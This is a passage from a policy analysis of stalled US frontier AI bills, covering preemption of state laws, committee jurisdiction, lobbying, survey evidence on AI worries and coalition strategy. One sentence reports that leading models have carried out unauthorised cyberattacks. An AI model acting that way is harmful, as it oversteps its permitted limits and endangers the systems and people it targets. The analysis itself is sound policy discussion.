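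On the definitional view, the trouble should come elsewhere in the bill, where licensed verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The duty of care in the Senate's children's bill requires a similar judgement. A Senate draft reported in September goes further, with negotiators seeking an outright duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). House Republicans who removed the duty of care from the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) said that they were worried about censorship. A duty to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon raises far fewer worries about lawful speech. If the same members oppose it anyway, their objection to KOSA's duty of care was probably about open-ended liability rather than censorship.

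Disagreement over state law has divided supporters of the AI bill, and each version has lost someone another version kept. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large platforms, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The July bill displaced fewer state rules and expressly preserved laws protecting minors, which won over several sceptics, but ARI still objected. The November revision lets stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not signed on.

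The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, suggested as a compromise in the July release that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Experience supports this, since the agency CISA missed its deadline for the CIRCIA rule by more than a year. If California's law lapsed first and the Commerce Department were as slow, Californians would be protected by neither state nor federal rules for more than a year. The drawback is that companies would have to follow both sets of rules during any overlap.

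The committee explanation is weaker here. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Speaker sent the July bill to Energy and Commerce and also to the Science Committee, which could clear it with a letter. Four of the six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, though IAPP noted in June that these include only two of the four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan, Houchin and Scott Peters, a California Democrat. The chair, Brett Guthrie, matters more. A Democrat will replace him in January, so if he was the obstacle, the bill should get a markup in 2027. If the Science Committee then holds it up, divided jurisdiction is to blame.

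If lobbying explains why bills stall, the revised bill should do worse than the July one, because it drops the national ceiling that industry groups wanted most. But the July bill also appeals to developers because it limits federal orders against their models. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the administration has been restricting models under legally questionable powers that give the affected company no due process. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a written finding before issuing a final order and carry the burden of justifying it at an expedited hearing, and the company could then go to court. No one else in the government could issue such orders. A company that fears a sudden order from the White House might value this protection more than relief from Illinois regulation. If the largest developers support the revised bill for this reason and it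 still stalls, that would seriously weaken the lobbying explanation.

Finally, the bill lapses in January, and its next good chance is as part of the defence authorisation for fiscal 2028, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027. On the gridlock view, Congress would include only the reporting duty, as it included CIRCIA in a funding bill, and leave out the licensing of verifiers. Passage of the whole Act as a separate bill would be the biggest surprise.

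### Whether worries about AI crowd each other out

Coalition-building would be harder if alarm about one kind of AI harm reduced alarm about another. Advocates have argued over this since 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs to pause work on their largest models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harms of existing systems, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) make a more recent version of this argument in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*. They ask why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws, and suggest that AI companies may really want a slowdown because of their high spending.

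Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested what they call the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a source of present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or beneficial, then said how concerned they were about various risks. The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

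This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about politics, because participants could be concerned about everything without having to choose which bill should get a week of Senate time. Each group also read one kind of headline, whereas members of Congress hear rival accounts at once. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) found that strong opposing frames tended to offset each other when people encountered them together. An experiment that gave participants both accounts, then asked them to choose between a chatbot bill and a frontier bill, would be better evidence about politics.

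Surveys suggest that alarm about AI crosses party lines but doesn't center on one harm. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among people who rated its risks to society as high, the most common reason, given by only 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, a harm that no bill in Congress addresses.

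Experts are also divided about AI. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Myriam Dunn Cavelty found a similar split between the technical researchers and social scientists who study cybersecurity. Experts who see AI as a tool would probably write rules for its users, and those who see it as an agent, rules for its developers.

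Senators seem able to worry about both present harms and catastrophe. John Hickenlooper's letter covers lost entry-level jobs and biological threats, and Chris Van Hollen's plan, as Giella describes it, combines independent evaluation of AI companies with the cost of data centres. Haworth complained that the June draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". People who care about present harms did not oppose rules against catastrophe, but they objected to giving up, in exchange, state laws that protect people now. Preemption therefore makes the two camps rivals over a bill's text, and supporters of a frontier bill without it may not need to win an argument about which harm is worse.

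### Where the comparison is weak

AI differs from the earlier subjects in several ways, some of which matter less than they seem to.

A frontier AI law would bind very few companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The 2012 cybersecurity bill would have covered power, water, banking and transport companies in nearly every senator's state, so fewer senators will hear from a worried local employer about a frontier law. But the companies they do hear from will be rich, well prepared and easier to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few firms with much at stake will work together more readily than the millions who would each gain a little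 from a rule.

Leading AI companies are also asking for some rules, which the Chamber of Commerce did not do for infrastructure. But company support has not reliably led to social media laws. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called in the *Washington Post* for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and Congress has passed no general law on any of the four. Supporting a principle is a weaker commitment than endorsing a specific bill, but KOSA stalled in the House even though Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it.

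AI is changing much faster than social media platforms did. Two years ago, the Associated Press notes, it was best known for tasks like looking things up and making images, and now the best models write their own developers' code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Frequent incidents give Congress more chances to conclude that existing rules are too weak, which Krehbiel's model requires for a new law. Legal definitions also become outdated faster. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced KOSA nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and an AI bill that took as long would regulate systems nobody uses any more. Still, Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn their draft into a bill.

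State activity on AI fits the older record well. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its frontier bill just before the June draft appeared, joining California and New York. States also led on data breaches. California began requiring companies to notify victims in 2003, 46 states had such laws by 2012, and all 50 did by 2018. Congress repeatedly considered a national rule but never passed a general one. Once states had acted, companies wanted a federal law mainly to displace the state laws, which consumer advocates preferred to keep. The 2022 privacy bill ran into the same problem. This history suggests that a federal ceiling gets harder to pass with each state that legislates, which makes Obernolte's original bargain less likely to succeed.

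From January, Congress and the President will belong to different parties, which matters less for lawmaking than people tend to assume. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress enacted important laws about as often under divided government as under unified government. Among the laws covered here, the 2015 information-sharing act came from a Republican Congress and a Democratic president, and the TikTok law came from a divided Congress. AI also doesn't split the parties neatly. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. The difficulty is that Trump wants a single light standard, so he may veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws alone, and overriding a veto would take a majority like KOSA's in 2024.

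### What each kind of coalition would cost

Coalitions have done best when they focused on one narrow harm. A bill on stolen model weights, for example, would target an obvious culprit with few defenders. But other harms would stay unregulated, perhaps for longer, because members who voted for the narrow bill could tell voters that they had acted. A narrow law can also achieve little. Prosecutors brought one case in three years under the new offence in the sex trafficking law.

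Members can instead back one rule for different reasons, as they did with the TikTok sale. After incident reporting, independent evaluation is the most promising candidate for this approach. Senator Hickenlooper's office asked for it in a letter, Van Hollen wants it to be mandatory, and both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill contain some form of it. The drawback appears after the law passes. The eventual TikTok deal let the new company license ByteDance's algorithm, so it did more for members worried about data than for those worried about Chinese influence. By then the coalition had no way to insist on different terms. Supporters of AI incident reporting could split in the same way over whether the public may read the reports, so they would do well to settle that in the bill.

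Delegating the definition to an agency gets a bill through while members still disagree. CIRCIA let an agency decide which incidents were substantial, and the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary set the minimum content of safety frameworks. Delegation causes delay and a second, less visible round of lobbying. It also became harder after the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress now has to say expressly that it is giving the agency the power to define a term. Democrats would also be giving that power to an official appointed by Trump's Commerce Secretary until at least January 2029. The June draft partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general see the non-public reports and share enforcement, so that, in the words of Congresswoman Trahan's office, the federal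 government "isn't a single point of failure".

Of the three, a single rule that members support for different reasons seems the best option for the next Congress, with a short, explicit delegation of authority over details that will quickly become outdated. Incident reporting fits, and CIRCIA is a precedent. Its sponsors would have to give up the federal ceiling, or limit it to subjects where a federal rule is already in effect, and accept losing some Republicans who joined for the ceiling. The government would learn when something has gone wrong with a frontier model, but the law would do little to prevent it.
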